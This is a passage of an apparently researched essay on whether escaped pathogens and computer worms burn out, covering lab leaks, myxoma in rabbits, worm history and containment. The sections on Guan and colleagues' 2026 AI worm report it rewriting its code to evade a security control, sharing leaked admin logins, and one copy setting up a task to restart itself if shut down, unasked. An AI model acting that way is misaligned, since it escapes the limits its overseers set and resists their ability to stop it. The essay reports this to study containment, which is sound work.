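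Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes carry between horses and people, may be a similar case. A 1995 epidemic in Venezuela and Colombia infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that local laboratories used to make diagnostic tests. But investigators became less sure that the 1995 epidemic was an escape after nearly identical viruses reappeared from 2000 onward, far from any laboratory that worked with them.

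### The dispute over COVID-19

The main evidence for a natural origin of COVID-19 comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan. Two papers in *Science* found that the earliest known cases clustered around the market. A 2024 paper in *Cell* found traces of the virus alongside traces of susceptible wild animals in one part of the market (both findings are described in Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?*, 2026). Michael Worobey, who worked on these papers, puts the odds of such a cluster after a laboratory leak at 1 in 10,000. That seems too confident, because a crowded market can amplify an outbreak that began elsewhere. The samples can't show whether infected animals or infected people left the virus there, and nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

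The case for a laboratory accident is more circumstantial. Wuhan has two major coronavirus research centres, one of which studied relatives of SARS, and several early patients had no known link to the market. China has not given investigators the staff health records and safety documents they asked for. But it also withheld the details WHO (2025) requested about animals sold at Wuhan's markets, so its secrecy doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Nobody has publicly shown that a laboratory had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

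Official assessments still disagree about the origin of SARS-CoV-2. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by a group of outside scientists, calls an animal origin the best-supported hypothesis but says that a laboratory accident can be neither ruled out nor proved. It found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation of the virus. The CIA now leans towards a laboratory origin with "low confidence", without having new intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. ProPublica reported that the Department of Energy and the FBI also favoured a laboratory origin, the department with low confidence and the FBI with moderate confidence.

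The American administration is much more definite about the origin of COVID. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a lab leak as the true origin, as does the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's June 2026 document release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. South Asian Herald reported that Anthony Fauci, who headed the American institute for infectious diseases, denies wrongdoing and that the intelligence agencies have not issued a new consensus. The published evidence makes an animal origin more likely, though the missing records could change that.

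### What the surveys count

Manheim and Lewis collected accidents and deliberate exposures involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. Blacksell and colleagues (*The Lancet Microbe*, 2024) searched journals and news reports for laboratory infections and escapes of any kind. Official records are broader because they also include incidents in which nobody fell ill. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites American reports of possible releases. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) analyse a compulsory reporting system in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*.

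| Survey | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Lewis, worldwide | 1975–2016 | 71 incidents |
| Blacksell and colleagues, worldwide | 2000–2021 | 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes |
| Dhawan and colleagues, worldwide | 1901–2024 | 70 leaks, 56 of which caused cases in the community |
| American release reports | 2004–2010 | 639 reports, 11 infections, no onward spread |
| Balbontin and colleagues, Canada | 2016–2022 | 928 events, 361 confirmed exposures |

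Manheim and Lewis found fewer than two events a year worldwide, while Canada alone recorded more than 130, most of them far less serious. Canadian laboratories had only three confirmed infections in 2023, at least two of them with bacteria better known for food poisoning, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*. Salmonella also caused more than half of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that errors in procedure accounted for 69% of the incidents in that survey.

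The worldwide totals are surely too low. A worker who reports an accident may get the blame, and the laboratory may lose funding. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 incidents on Manheim and Lewis's list. Many of the others are public only because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested records from American universities, which also helps explain why most of the listed incidents are American. Reporting is even worse in secret programmes. The US biological weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, and the full number came out decades later.

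Manheim and Lewis therefore call their total a lower bound. Their list is also unreliable on details. It classes smallpox as a bacterium and gives four infected farm sites for the Pirbright escape, while later work counted eight infected premises.

### Worms that went further than their authors wanted

Somebody usually has to launch a computer worm, but its author may badly misjudge how it will spread. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a small program meant to spread quietly across the early internet. It had no destructive code. Before staying on a machine, it checked whether another copy was already running there. Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made the program ignore that answer one time in seven.

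The Morris worm copied itself onto already infected machines one time in seven, which was far too often. A machine that the worm tried to infect 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, which used up its computing power until the machine was unusable. Morris asked a friend to send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help much. The usual figure is 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, though this began as a guess. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

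Stuxnet's authors, widely believed to be the American and Israeli governments, were much more careful. The worm sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant had no direct internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB drives and local networks. A security company in Belarus found it in June 2010. By September, Symantec, another security company, had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

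Stuxnet's developers tried to limit its spread. An infected USB drive was supposed to clean itself after infecting three computers, but a limit of three can't keep R below one, and Stuxnet also spread in other ways. Restricting the sabotage code worked much better. It ran only when it found the particular industrial equipment it targeted, so most victims suffered little beyond the cost of removing the worm. WannaCry's developers took no such precautions when they used an exploit that someone had stolen from the NSA.

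### What a small annual risk adds up to

A laboratory that has one escape in 500 years sounds safe. Its chance of an escape in a given year is 0.2%. If p is that chance and every laboratory-year is independent,

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − p)^(laboratories × years)

If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape from 100 laboratories over ten years is 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86%. If one escape in ten starts an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.02% per laboratory, and the chance of at least one epidemic over the same period is 1 − 0.9998^1000, or 18%.

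These inputs are illustrative, but the 0.2% is based on real data. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers who argued in 2014 for a moratorium on creating new pandemic pathogens, found four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of American data. Because there were only four infections, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.05% to 0.5%.

| Annual chance per laboratory | At least one escape in 1,000 laboratory-years | At least one epidemic, if one escape in ten starts one |
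|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 39% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 86% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 39% |

These totals would barely change if the risk were concentrated in a few laboratories. Ten laboratories with a 2% annual risk, alongside 90 with no risk, would give almost the same result as 100 laboratories at 0.2% each. The distribution still matters a great deal for prevention, because fixing those ten laboratories would remove all of the risk.

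Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied their infection rate by a 5 to 60% chance that an infection with a newly created, transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic. That gave a pandemic risk of about 0.01 to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did this work. They assumed such a pandemic would infect roughly a quarter to a third of the world and kill at least 1% of those infected, or about 20 million people. Even at the lowest risk, the expected toll was therefore about 2,000 deaths per laboratory per year.

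Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, replied in 2015 that average American laboratories were the wrong comparison because his staff worked under stricter conditions, were vaccinated against the virus and would go into quarantine after an accident. Taking these precautions into account, he put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

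Fouchier had a point about the averages, because the American data count infected workers, not escapes into the community, and the pathogens involved mostly don't spread between people. But his own figure is hard to believe. Multiplying the benefits of several precautions gives the right answer only if the precautions fail independently, and several can fail at once in a badly run or unlucky laboratory. The Beijing institute used an untested method to kill the SARS virus, let live virus into rooms where people weren't protected against it, and was slow to recognise the first infections.

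No one has enough data to settle the argument. Even the 11 American infections without onward spread are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each had a one-in-ten chance of starting an epidemic, there would still be about a 31% chance that none of them did.

### Why most escapes went nowhere

About 30 of the 71 incidents listed by Manheim and Lewis involve anthrax, brucella or Q fever, which hardly spread from person to person (R is close to zero). Such leaks can still do great harm. In 1979 a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax because a filter was missing, and at least 66 people died. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and let brucella out in its waste gas, and more than 10,000 people tested positive. But these were more like chemical leaks, because the harm depended on how much each site released.

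When the pathogen could spread, people usually noticed the infection in time to contain it. Smallpox causes an obvious rash, and SARS patients were rarely infectious without symptoms, so officials could trace the contacts of infected people. Officials could also act on a single suspected case. After a Chicago researcher died of plague caught in the laboratory in 2009, 92 contacts received preventive antibiotics, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*.

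Flu escapes are harder to detect early. In the simulations in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, containment had a more than 90% chance of working only if R0 was 1.5 or less, and 5 to 15% of escapes went undetected. The 1977 virus spread among young people who had no immunity but mostly had mild illness, so its spread was hard to notice. Spread among the Australian rabbits was similarly hard to notice because no doctors were examining them.

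The number of introductions matters too. In 2004 and 2005, a supplier of laboratory test kits sent samples of H2N2, the flu that caused the 1957 pandemic, to thousands of laboratories around the world. Nobody under about 36 had immunity to it. No infections followed, but the mistake could have started many chains of transmission at once.

### How the AI worm researchers contained their worm

Guan and colleagues had to prevent an accidental escape when they tested their AI worm in 2026. They ran it only on virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside a real one. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines and controls what they can reach. They assumed the worm could take over everything inside a virtual machine, so they put all their safeguards outside. This was sensible, because the worm rewrote its own code several times after an attack failed, sometimes to get around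 a security control.

The worm's test network had four layers of protection. The first blocked all outgoing traffic from the virtual machines unless a rule specifically allowed it. The second was a fake internet, which gave the worm a stored copy from a local server when it tried to download software. The third cut off the remaining routes out of the physical servers. The fourth was a cryptographic check that stopped the worm from running anywhere but the test network, so a copy that got out by accident should have been inert. Other programs checked the rules continuously and repaired any that stopped working.

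This is considerably better than a single barrier, but the four layers aren't fully independent because they all rely on the hypervisor's host system or the services around it. A serious flaw there could weaken several at once. People can also misconfigure such a system, as Anthropic and its partner did when they left supposedly isolated security tests connected to the internet.

The fourth layer protects better against accidents than against theft, because a thief could try to remove the check from a stolen copy of the code. The researchers therefore restricted the code to their own team and left important details out of the paper. They also consulted their university and told the Canadian government before publishing. They plan to release the test network to everyone but give the worm only to researchers who pass vetting. Each researcher who gets a copy will also have to contain it.

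## Do replicating threats burn out on their own?

Such precautions would matter less if escaped agents usually died out on their own, and history gives some reason to hope they do. No pathogen has ended civilisation in thousands of years, and no computer worm has done so since 1988. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people and the flu of 1918 killed around 50 million worldwide, but both epidemics ended before anyone had a vaccine or an effective drug. Something else must have limited them, and it might also limit future threats.

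This argument is weaker than it seems. People can only look back on disasters that left survivors, so the lack of a disaster that killed everyone is partly guaranteed. The record also includes regional catastrophes. The native population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90% in the century and a half after 1492, as smallpox, measles and other new diseases arrived along with war and forced labour, and the Aztec and Inca states collapsed. A threat could also cause worldwide damage while falling far short of ending civilisation. So when each limit takes effect matters as much as whether it exists.

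### The trade-off between deadliness and spread

For much of the twentieth century, biologists expected pathogens to become harmless over time, because a pathogen gains nothing by killing the host it lives in. In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May replaced this idea with a more careful one. A pathogen that multiplies faster in the body tends to be more infectious, but it also tends to kill sooner, which ends the infection. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, give the standard formula:

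R0 = transmission rate / (recovery rate + death rate)

The transmission rate is the number of people a victim infects per day, and the other two rates determine how many days the infection lasts. If the transmission rate rises more and more slowly as a strain gets deadlier, R0 is highest at an intermediate death rate. The table is based on two illustrative assumptions, that the transmission rate grows with the square root of the death rate and that the highest R0 is 3.

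| Share of victims killed | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

In this example, the most successful strain would kill half the people it infected. A strain that killed 90% would tend to evolve into a milder one, while a strain that killed 10% would tend to become deadlier. The 90% strain has an R0 of 1.8, so it could cause a large epidemic before a milder strain replaced it.

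### A virus among rabbits

The best test of the theory began in 1950, when Australian scientists infected wild rabbits with myxoma, a South American virus, at five sites in the Murray Valley. The virus causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host but killed about 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected. It spread poorly at first and seemed to die out, as in earlier trials. That December it reappeared and swept across south-eastern Australia (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). It killed tens of millions of rabbits, possibly hundreds of millions, including 99% or more of some local populations.

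Slightly milder strains then took over, as Anderson and May's theory would predict. Mosquitoes carried the virus from the skin of one sick rabbit to the next. The original strain killed rabbits within about 13 days, while a rabbit with a milder strain lived for two to four weeks, so more mosquitoes bit it. The rabbit's immune system controlled the mildest strains before they could spread much.

*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that the milder strains that dominated within two years still killed 90 to 99% of infected rabbits. For the next three decades, most strains killed between 70 and 95% of laboratory rabbits.

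Wild rabbits were also evolving. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, scientists took rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with one standard strain. It killed 90% of those taken at the start of the study but only 26% of those taken after seven yearly outbreaks. Resistance spread because the disease killed most of the rabbits without it. This took about seven generations, which is seven years for rabbits but would be nearly two centuries for people.

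The virus then became deadlier again. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most strains from the 1990s caused fatal immune collapse in laboratory rabbits without resistance. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) first tested five strains collected in 2012. With three of them, every rabbit died or became so ill that the researchers put it down. These strains would probably kill fewer wild rabbits, which have inherited some resistance, but a population without resistance would be little better off than rabbits were in 1950.

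Myxoma limited itself in the sense that it never wiped out Australia's rabbits. But in the early 1990s, 40 years after its release, rabbit numbers were still only about 5% of their former level in farming areas and 25% in the rangelands.

Europe's epidemic started in June 1952, when the owner of an estate in north-western France infected two rabbits with the virus to control the population on his land. The virus spread through Western Europe despite strenuous efforts to stop it, partly because people spread it deliberately. Britain lost an estimated 99% of its wild rabbits and France 90 to 95%.

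### When killing the host costs the pathogen nothing

Anderson and May's argument works only if victims die while they could still infect others. Most people who die of COVID-19 die after their infectious period, so their deaths hardly reduce the number of people they infect. Partly for this reason, Kun and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict whether COVID-19 will become milder. HIV kills even more slowly, usually taking about ten years to cause AIDS without treatment, and it has killed more than 40 million people. Studies have found that its virulence fell in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland and rose in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. Smallpox apparently became deadlier over the centuries.

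Killing the host also does less to limit a pathogen's spread if the pathogen can survive outside the body. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) describes a comparison of 16 human respiratory pathogens in which the deadlier ones, such as smallpox and tuberculosis, tended to survive longer in the environment. Some vaccines also make killing hosts quickly less of a barrier to spread. The vaccine against Marek's disease, a herpes infection of poultry, keeps birds alive but lets them pass on the virus, so strains that quickly kill unvaccinated birds can still spread. The Marek's case is unusual, and Kun and colleagues don't expect vaccines in general to make diseases deadlier.

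Direct evidence for the trade-off between transmission and virulence is thin, even where its assumptions seem reasonable. Cressler and colleagues call demonstrations of it "surprisingly uncommon", perhaps because the experiments are hard to do. A later meta-analysis found only nine studies of the link. The relationship was roughly in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant. It would be unwise to rely on such a weak pattern for protection against a new disease.

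### Two fungi that didn't burn out

A pathogen with several kinds of host can destroy one of them and keep spreading in the others. The chytrid fungus, which infects amphibians, probably came from Asia and travelled with human trade. According to *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*, researchers had found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they sampled. Many of these species have not declined, but for others the fungus is catastrophic. The mountain chicken, a large Caribbean frog, lost more than 85% of its population on Dominica in under 18 months (*Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*).

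Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, concluded that the chytrid fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species. Of these, 90 were extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, before anyone had discovered the fungus. By 2019, 60 species showed early signs of recovery and 197 were still declining. Scheele and colleagues attribute the losses to the fungus's wide range of hosts, its survival in tolerant species and in the environment, and its continued deadliness.

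Other biologists dispute the figure of 501. Lambert et al. (2020) re-examined the published data and rated the evidence differently for more than half of the species. For many of them, they found only expert opinion. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020) replied that this reading was too narrow and stood by their number. The count may well be too high, but both sides agree that chytrid has done serious harm. A few well-documented collapses are enough to refute the idea that pathogens always end up sparing their hosts.

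Chestnut blight, an Asian fungus, was found in New York in 1904 and killed three to four billion American chestnuts over the next half-century. It can persist after killing the trees because it also lives on oaks, which it harms much less, and because the roots of dead chestnuts keep sending up shoots for it to infect. In parts of Europe, a virus that infects the fungus has made it milder, and chestnuts have recovered. The virus has spread poorly in most of North America, where the American chestnut survives mainly as sprouts.

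### Why a designed agent could escape the trade-off

Evolution can favour a milder strain only once one exists, and that strain then needs time to spread. Suppose a million people have a deadly virus with an R0 of 2, and one other person has a milder version with an R0 of 3. If nothing slowed either of them, then after 13 generations, or about two months at five days per generation, the deadly version would have about eight billion cases, roughly the world's population, and the milder version only 1.6 million. Real epidemics slow down well before everybody has caught the disease, but the milder strain would still spread far too late.

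The trade-off also describes strains that have competed with one another, which a newly made pathogen has not. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* describes it as a genetic constraint that modellers assume, linking traits that could otherwise evolve separately. Nobody knows how tightly those traits are linked in practice. An attacker also wouldn't need the most successful possible strain, because one that would lose to milder competitors within a few years could still do its damage if its R was above 1 when it was released.

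The best reply is that making a pathogen spread well is hard. Natural pathogens have been through many rounds of selection for spreading between hosts, while a designer can't easily test an agent in people. Changing one trait often damages another. For example, the bird flu virus that Fouchier's laboratory adapted to spread between ferrets killed none of the ferrets that caught it through the air. And if a harmful trait doesn't help the pathogen spread, mutations can remove the trait without reducing its spread.

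Many attempts to make a dangerous pathogen would therefore probably fail. That makes a disaster less likely, but no smaller if one attempt succeeds. The risk of failure is also less relevant to the accidental release of a natural pathogen, which already spreads well. Harmful traits can also last a long time. Laboratories had kept the myxoma virus going in rabbits for about 40 years before Australia released it, and it still killed nearly every wild rabbit that caught it.

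### Immunity and fear

Every epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect. In the standard model with even mixing, the share who catch the disease, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

A disease with an R0 of 3 eventually infects 94% of people. Once two thirds of people have caught it and become immune, R falls below 1, but the many people who are ill at that point go on to infect others. If the disease killed 1% of those it infected, about 75 million people would die worldwide before immunity ended the epidemic. The arithmetic is the same if victims die instead of recovering, since either way the pathogen can't infect them again.

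Fear slows an outbreak sooner. In the spring of 2020, visits to American businesses fell by 60 percentage points. Using phone data, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated that legal restrictions explained only seven of those points. Most people stayed away by choice. A disease that visibly killed half the people it infected would presumably frighten people far more than COVID-19 did.

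However, people react to illness and death, which come some time after infection. If deaths follow infections by three weeks and infections double every 4.2 days, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, infections will have grown 32-fold by the time the first victims die. People also relax when deaths fall, so fear tends to hold R near 1 and seldom ends an epidemic. Fear does nothing against a pathogen nobody has noticed, such as HIV in the 1970s. Avoiding sick people may even help strains that cause fewer symptoms. *Death is overrated* explores the related idea that the risk of detection may shape how harmful a pathogen becomes.

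### What stops a computer worm

Computer worms have no equivalent of the deadliness trade-off, because ordinary worms don't mutate into milder ones. They run out of vulnerable machines only after infecting nearly all those they could reach. For AI worms, the shortage of machines that can run the model is a tighter limit, at least for now.

A worm can also clog the network it needs, as Slammer did within minutes. This slows its spread, but the congestion also harms the network's users. Of the past worms Halstead and Righetti list, Melissa, Slammer and Sasser did almost all their damage through traffic. A slower worm would avoid clogging the network.

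Some worms remove competing worms from the computers they infect. In 2004, Netsky deleted MyDoom and Bagle. A year earlier, Nachi had removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, but its search for new machines overloaded networks too. Competition affects which worm controls a machine, but the machine usually ends up infected either way.

Bugs sometimes stop a worm early. A mistake crippled the first version of Code Red, and WannaCry had an accidental off-switch. But bugs can also make a worm more harmful, as Morris discovered in 1988, and an AI worm may be able to work around its author's mistakes or even benefit from them. ReversingLabs, a software security company, points to an accident in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, who left a file containing administrator logins in the worm's own package. One copy found the logins and shared them with the others, and the worm suddenly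 spread much faster. Another copy, without being told to, set up a task that would restart it if anybody shut it down.

### Why big worms became rare after 2005

Halstead and Righetti use a list of major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. It has 13 worms between 1999 and 2004 but only four in the next 19 years: Storm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. The list includes only worms with a published damage estimate of more than $800 million, and many of these estimates are unreliable. But infection counts also suggest that many of the early worms were large, so the decline is probably real.

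Better email filters must have helped, because ten of the 13 early worms spread at least partly by email. By 2004 Microsoft's filter was catching more than 90% of unwanted messages. Microsoft had also begun releasing patches on a regular schedule, and in 2004 a change to the default settings of Windows XP raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5% to 90%. For a worm as contagious as Code Red, with an R0 of 43, that would lower R from about 41 to 4.3, but R has to fall below 1 for a worm to die out. That year's big update to Windows XP also switched on a firewall that refused most uninvited connections, and home routers did much the same.

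Another explanation is that criminals came to prefer quiet profit, since a worm that breaks computers or makes the news is bad for business. Storm and Conficker were both built to make money. Conficker infected about ten million machines, but its creators never used them for a major attack because they feared prosecution. The preference for quiet profit explains why some later worms did little harm, but not why there were so few of them. Some early worm writers seem to have wanted to cause chaos or prove their skill, and there is no reason to think such people disappeared.

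The leak of EternalBlue was a rough test of the two explanations. WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging worms ever, followed within three months, whereas the leak should have made little difference if the main change had been in what attackers wanted. Governments were apparently behind both worms, so this doesn't prove that amateurs had wanted to release one and lacked only the means. Still, it fits Halstead and Righetti's view that the main obstacle is how hard such an exploit is to make. They think WannaCry and NotPetya needed at least a year of work at the level of a government agency. ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks.

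The worms didn't burn out on their own. Software companies made them much harder to write, mostly by protecting millions of users who never had to do anything. AI could make them easier to write again. In a small survey, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage within a year. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers make exploits of this quality.

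### Mirai and Shai-Hulud

Mirai isn't on Johansmeyer's list, but in 2016 it spread among devices that Microsoft's improvements had never covered, such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each infected device tried about 60 common factory-set logins on devices at random addresses. It sent any that worked to the attackers' server, which then installed the malware, so Mirai depended on a central point more than a pure worm does. Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. On 21 October attackers used it to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unreachable for hours.

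An American government alert that month explained that Mirai stayed only in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removed it. But unless the owner also changed the password, the device could quickly be reinfected. Mirai therefore persisted even though restarts kept removing it from individual devices. One of its authors had published the code, and other people soon released new versions, which competed for the same devices.

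In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud attacked npm, a public library of code that programmers use in their own software. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login details. If it found the programmer's npm login, it published infected versions of that person's packages. It didn't need a flaw in anyone's software, so there was nothing to patch. The American cybersecurity agency CISA reported on 23 September that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages.

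This outbreak didn't burn out on its own either. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained signs of the worm. It could do this because every copy had to pass through npm. In November a new version spread to hundreds more packages and stole more logins. If it found none to steal, it tried to delete the user's files.

### Which limits come in time

| Limit | When it acts | Could a designer avoid it? |
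|---|---|---|
| Chance extinction of the first few infections | Before serious harm | Partly |
| Poor spread or bugs | Before serious harm, if at all | Often, with enough skill |
| The author's restraint | Before serious harm | It depends entirely on the author |
| Network congestion | Within minutes for a fast worm, but the congestion is itself harmful | Yes |
| Fear and avoidance | After people notice the harm | Partly, since some agents spread unnoticed |
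| Immunity, death or a shortage of vulnerable machines | After the agent has reached most of its possible victims | No |
| Evolution of milder strains | Usually after years, and sometimes never | It doesn't apply to ordinary worms |

Running out of victims is the most dependable of these limits, but it comes too late to prevent serious harm. The earlier limits are useful and probably explain why many releases come to nothing, but each can fail. Stuxnet's developers restricted its sabotage code to one kind of equipment because they had a particular target in mind. An attacker who has no particular target and wants as much damage as possible has no reason for such restraint.

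## Can rapid response and general-purpose defences contain a release?

Most natural limits on spread act late, so containing a release usually takes deliberate effort. But defenders only have to bring R below 1, which doesn't require catching the attacker or protecting every target.

Some protections also work against agents that nobody has seen before. An air filter catches new viruses as well as old ones, and separating networks slows a worm whichever flaw it uses. Thousands of building owners and network managers can install these protections without monitoring anyone, which is the best argument for decentralised defence. Cleaner air would also be worth having in an ordinary winter. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), which the biologist Kevin Esvelt wrote for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, puts American losses from common infectious diseases at about $300 billion in 2017.

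### How fast a response has to be

The Code Red worm took about 14 hours to infect almost 360,000 machines in 2001, with infections doubling every 37 minutes. In 2003, infections by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network managers were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* found that this only relieved congestion and did nothing to limit the spread. Slammer was also easy to block because little else used the same network port. Blocking a worm that attacked web servers would have cut off access to websites too.

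*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly defenders would have to act against a worm like Code Red. It compared blocking the address of each infected machine with blocking any message that contained the worm's code.

In the simulation, each infected machine found about three new victims an hour at first, so blocking its address within 20 minutes kept R below 1. Defenders could take up to two hours if they blocked the worm's code instead, because one description of the code stops every copy at once. Both figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part. Against a worm ten times as fast, defenders had to block addresses within three minutes, or the code within 18 minutes, to limit infections to 10% of vulnerable machines. Slammer's doubling time implies that defenders would have had about 80 seconds to block its code before it reached 1% of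 its victims.

Containment also depended on which networks did the blocking. With a two-hour delay, filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks still let the Code Red-like worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most of the other networks' traffic passes through those providers. But against the worm that spread ten times as fast, even the top 100 providers couldn't keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm kept spreading along the few routes they didn't cover.

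An AI worm would be harder to recognise, because it can vary its code and attacks. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy looks different, blocking by code works no better than blocking by address. But the AI worms researchers have tested are far slower than Code Red, so blocking individual machines in time is more realistic.

### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. Each day the worm calculated a new list of 250 web addresses, which each infected computer tried to contact. The worm's author needed to register only one of them to send new instructions to millions of machines.

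Security researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses first. One small company initially did this at its own expense. Microsoft, academic researchers, antivirus firms and the organisations that run the internet's naming system then joined it, and the group became the Conficker Working Group. In February 2009 the worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day, spread over about 110 national and general domains such as .com. The group had less than three weeks to get more than 100 countries to help. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) concludes that this kind of blocking "does not scale", and reports that some national registries refused to block anything without a court order.

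The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) reports that members of the working group saw keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines as their biggest success, and failing to clean those machines as their biggest failure. The working group probably deserves only part of the credit for that success. The worm's author still updated nearly a million computers to a version that could also pass instructions directly from one infected machine to another, and may have held back from using them for fear of prosecution.

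The group limited the harm each infection could do but hardly affected R. Limiting the harm was valuable because Conficker relied on instructions from its operators. The same approach would do little against an AI worm that carries its own model and needs no instructions.

Cleaning millions of home computers would probably require help from internet providers. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that providers disconnect infected computers, clean and update them, and then let them back online.

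### Why health officials could stop SARS

SARS spread to Asia, Australia, Europe and North America in 2003 and killed fewer than 800 people. Health officials stopped it without a vaccine, by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. *Avian Influenza* explains that this worked largely because people with SARS, unlike people with flu, were not contagious before they had symptoms.

Christophe Fraser and colleagues identified the main factors in 2004, as *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* recounts. They are R0, the time between one infection and the next, and the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms. Call that share θ, and let e be the proportion of later transmission that isolation prevents. Then

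R = R0 × (1 − e × (1 − θ))

The table shows R when isolation prevents 90% of transmission after symptoms begin.

| Transmission before or without symptoms (θ) | R0 = 2 | R0 = 3 | R0 = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Isolating people with symptoms could contain SARS because its R0 was about 3 and little transmission happened before symptoms. If half of COVID-19's transmission happened before or without symptoms, even instant and perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would have left the original virus with an R of about 1.3, enough to keep spreading. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* likewise finds that isolating people with symptoms can't control an outbreak on its own when R0 and the share of transmission before or without symptoms are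 both high.

Contact tracing lets officials quarantine people before they become infectious, but it takes time and misses some contacts. A model in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* gives a more pessimistic result than the table: when R0 was above 2.5, tracing and isolation succeeded only if less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. Tracing also needs to start early. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* notes that it worked against smallpox and SARS but not in Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, which people noticed too late.

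### Ring vaccination

Health workers also had time to vaccinate people after they were exposed to smallpox. People usually fell ill about 12 days after infection, and a vaccination in the first few days could still protect them. Teams could therefore find a patient by the rash, vaccinate everyone the patient had met, and then vaccinate those people's contacts. This ring of immune people stopped the virus with far fewer doses than mass vaccination required.

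The ring mattered because isolation alone may not have been enough. *Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain* presents a model in which isolating 90% of patients after the first, feverish stage brings R down to exactly 1. Any further measure that reduces transmission would then end the outbreak.

Ring vaccination can work against other diseases too. In a 2015 trial in Guinea, researchers vaccinated the contacts of Ebola patients, and nobody in the group vaccinated without delay fell ill from the tenth day onward. But the researchers already had an experimental vaccine to test, whereas for a new disease someone would have to develop one first.

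### Vaccines in 100 days

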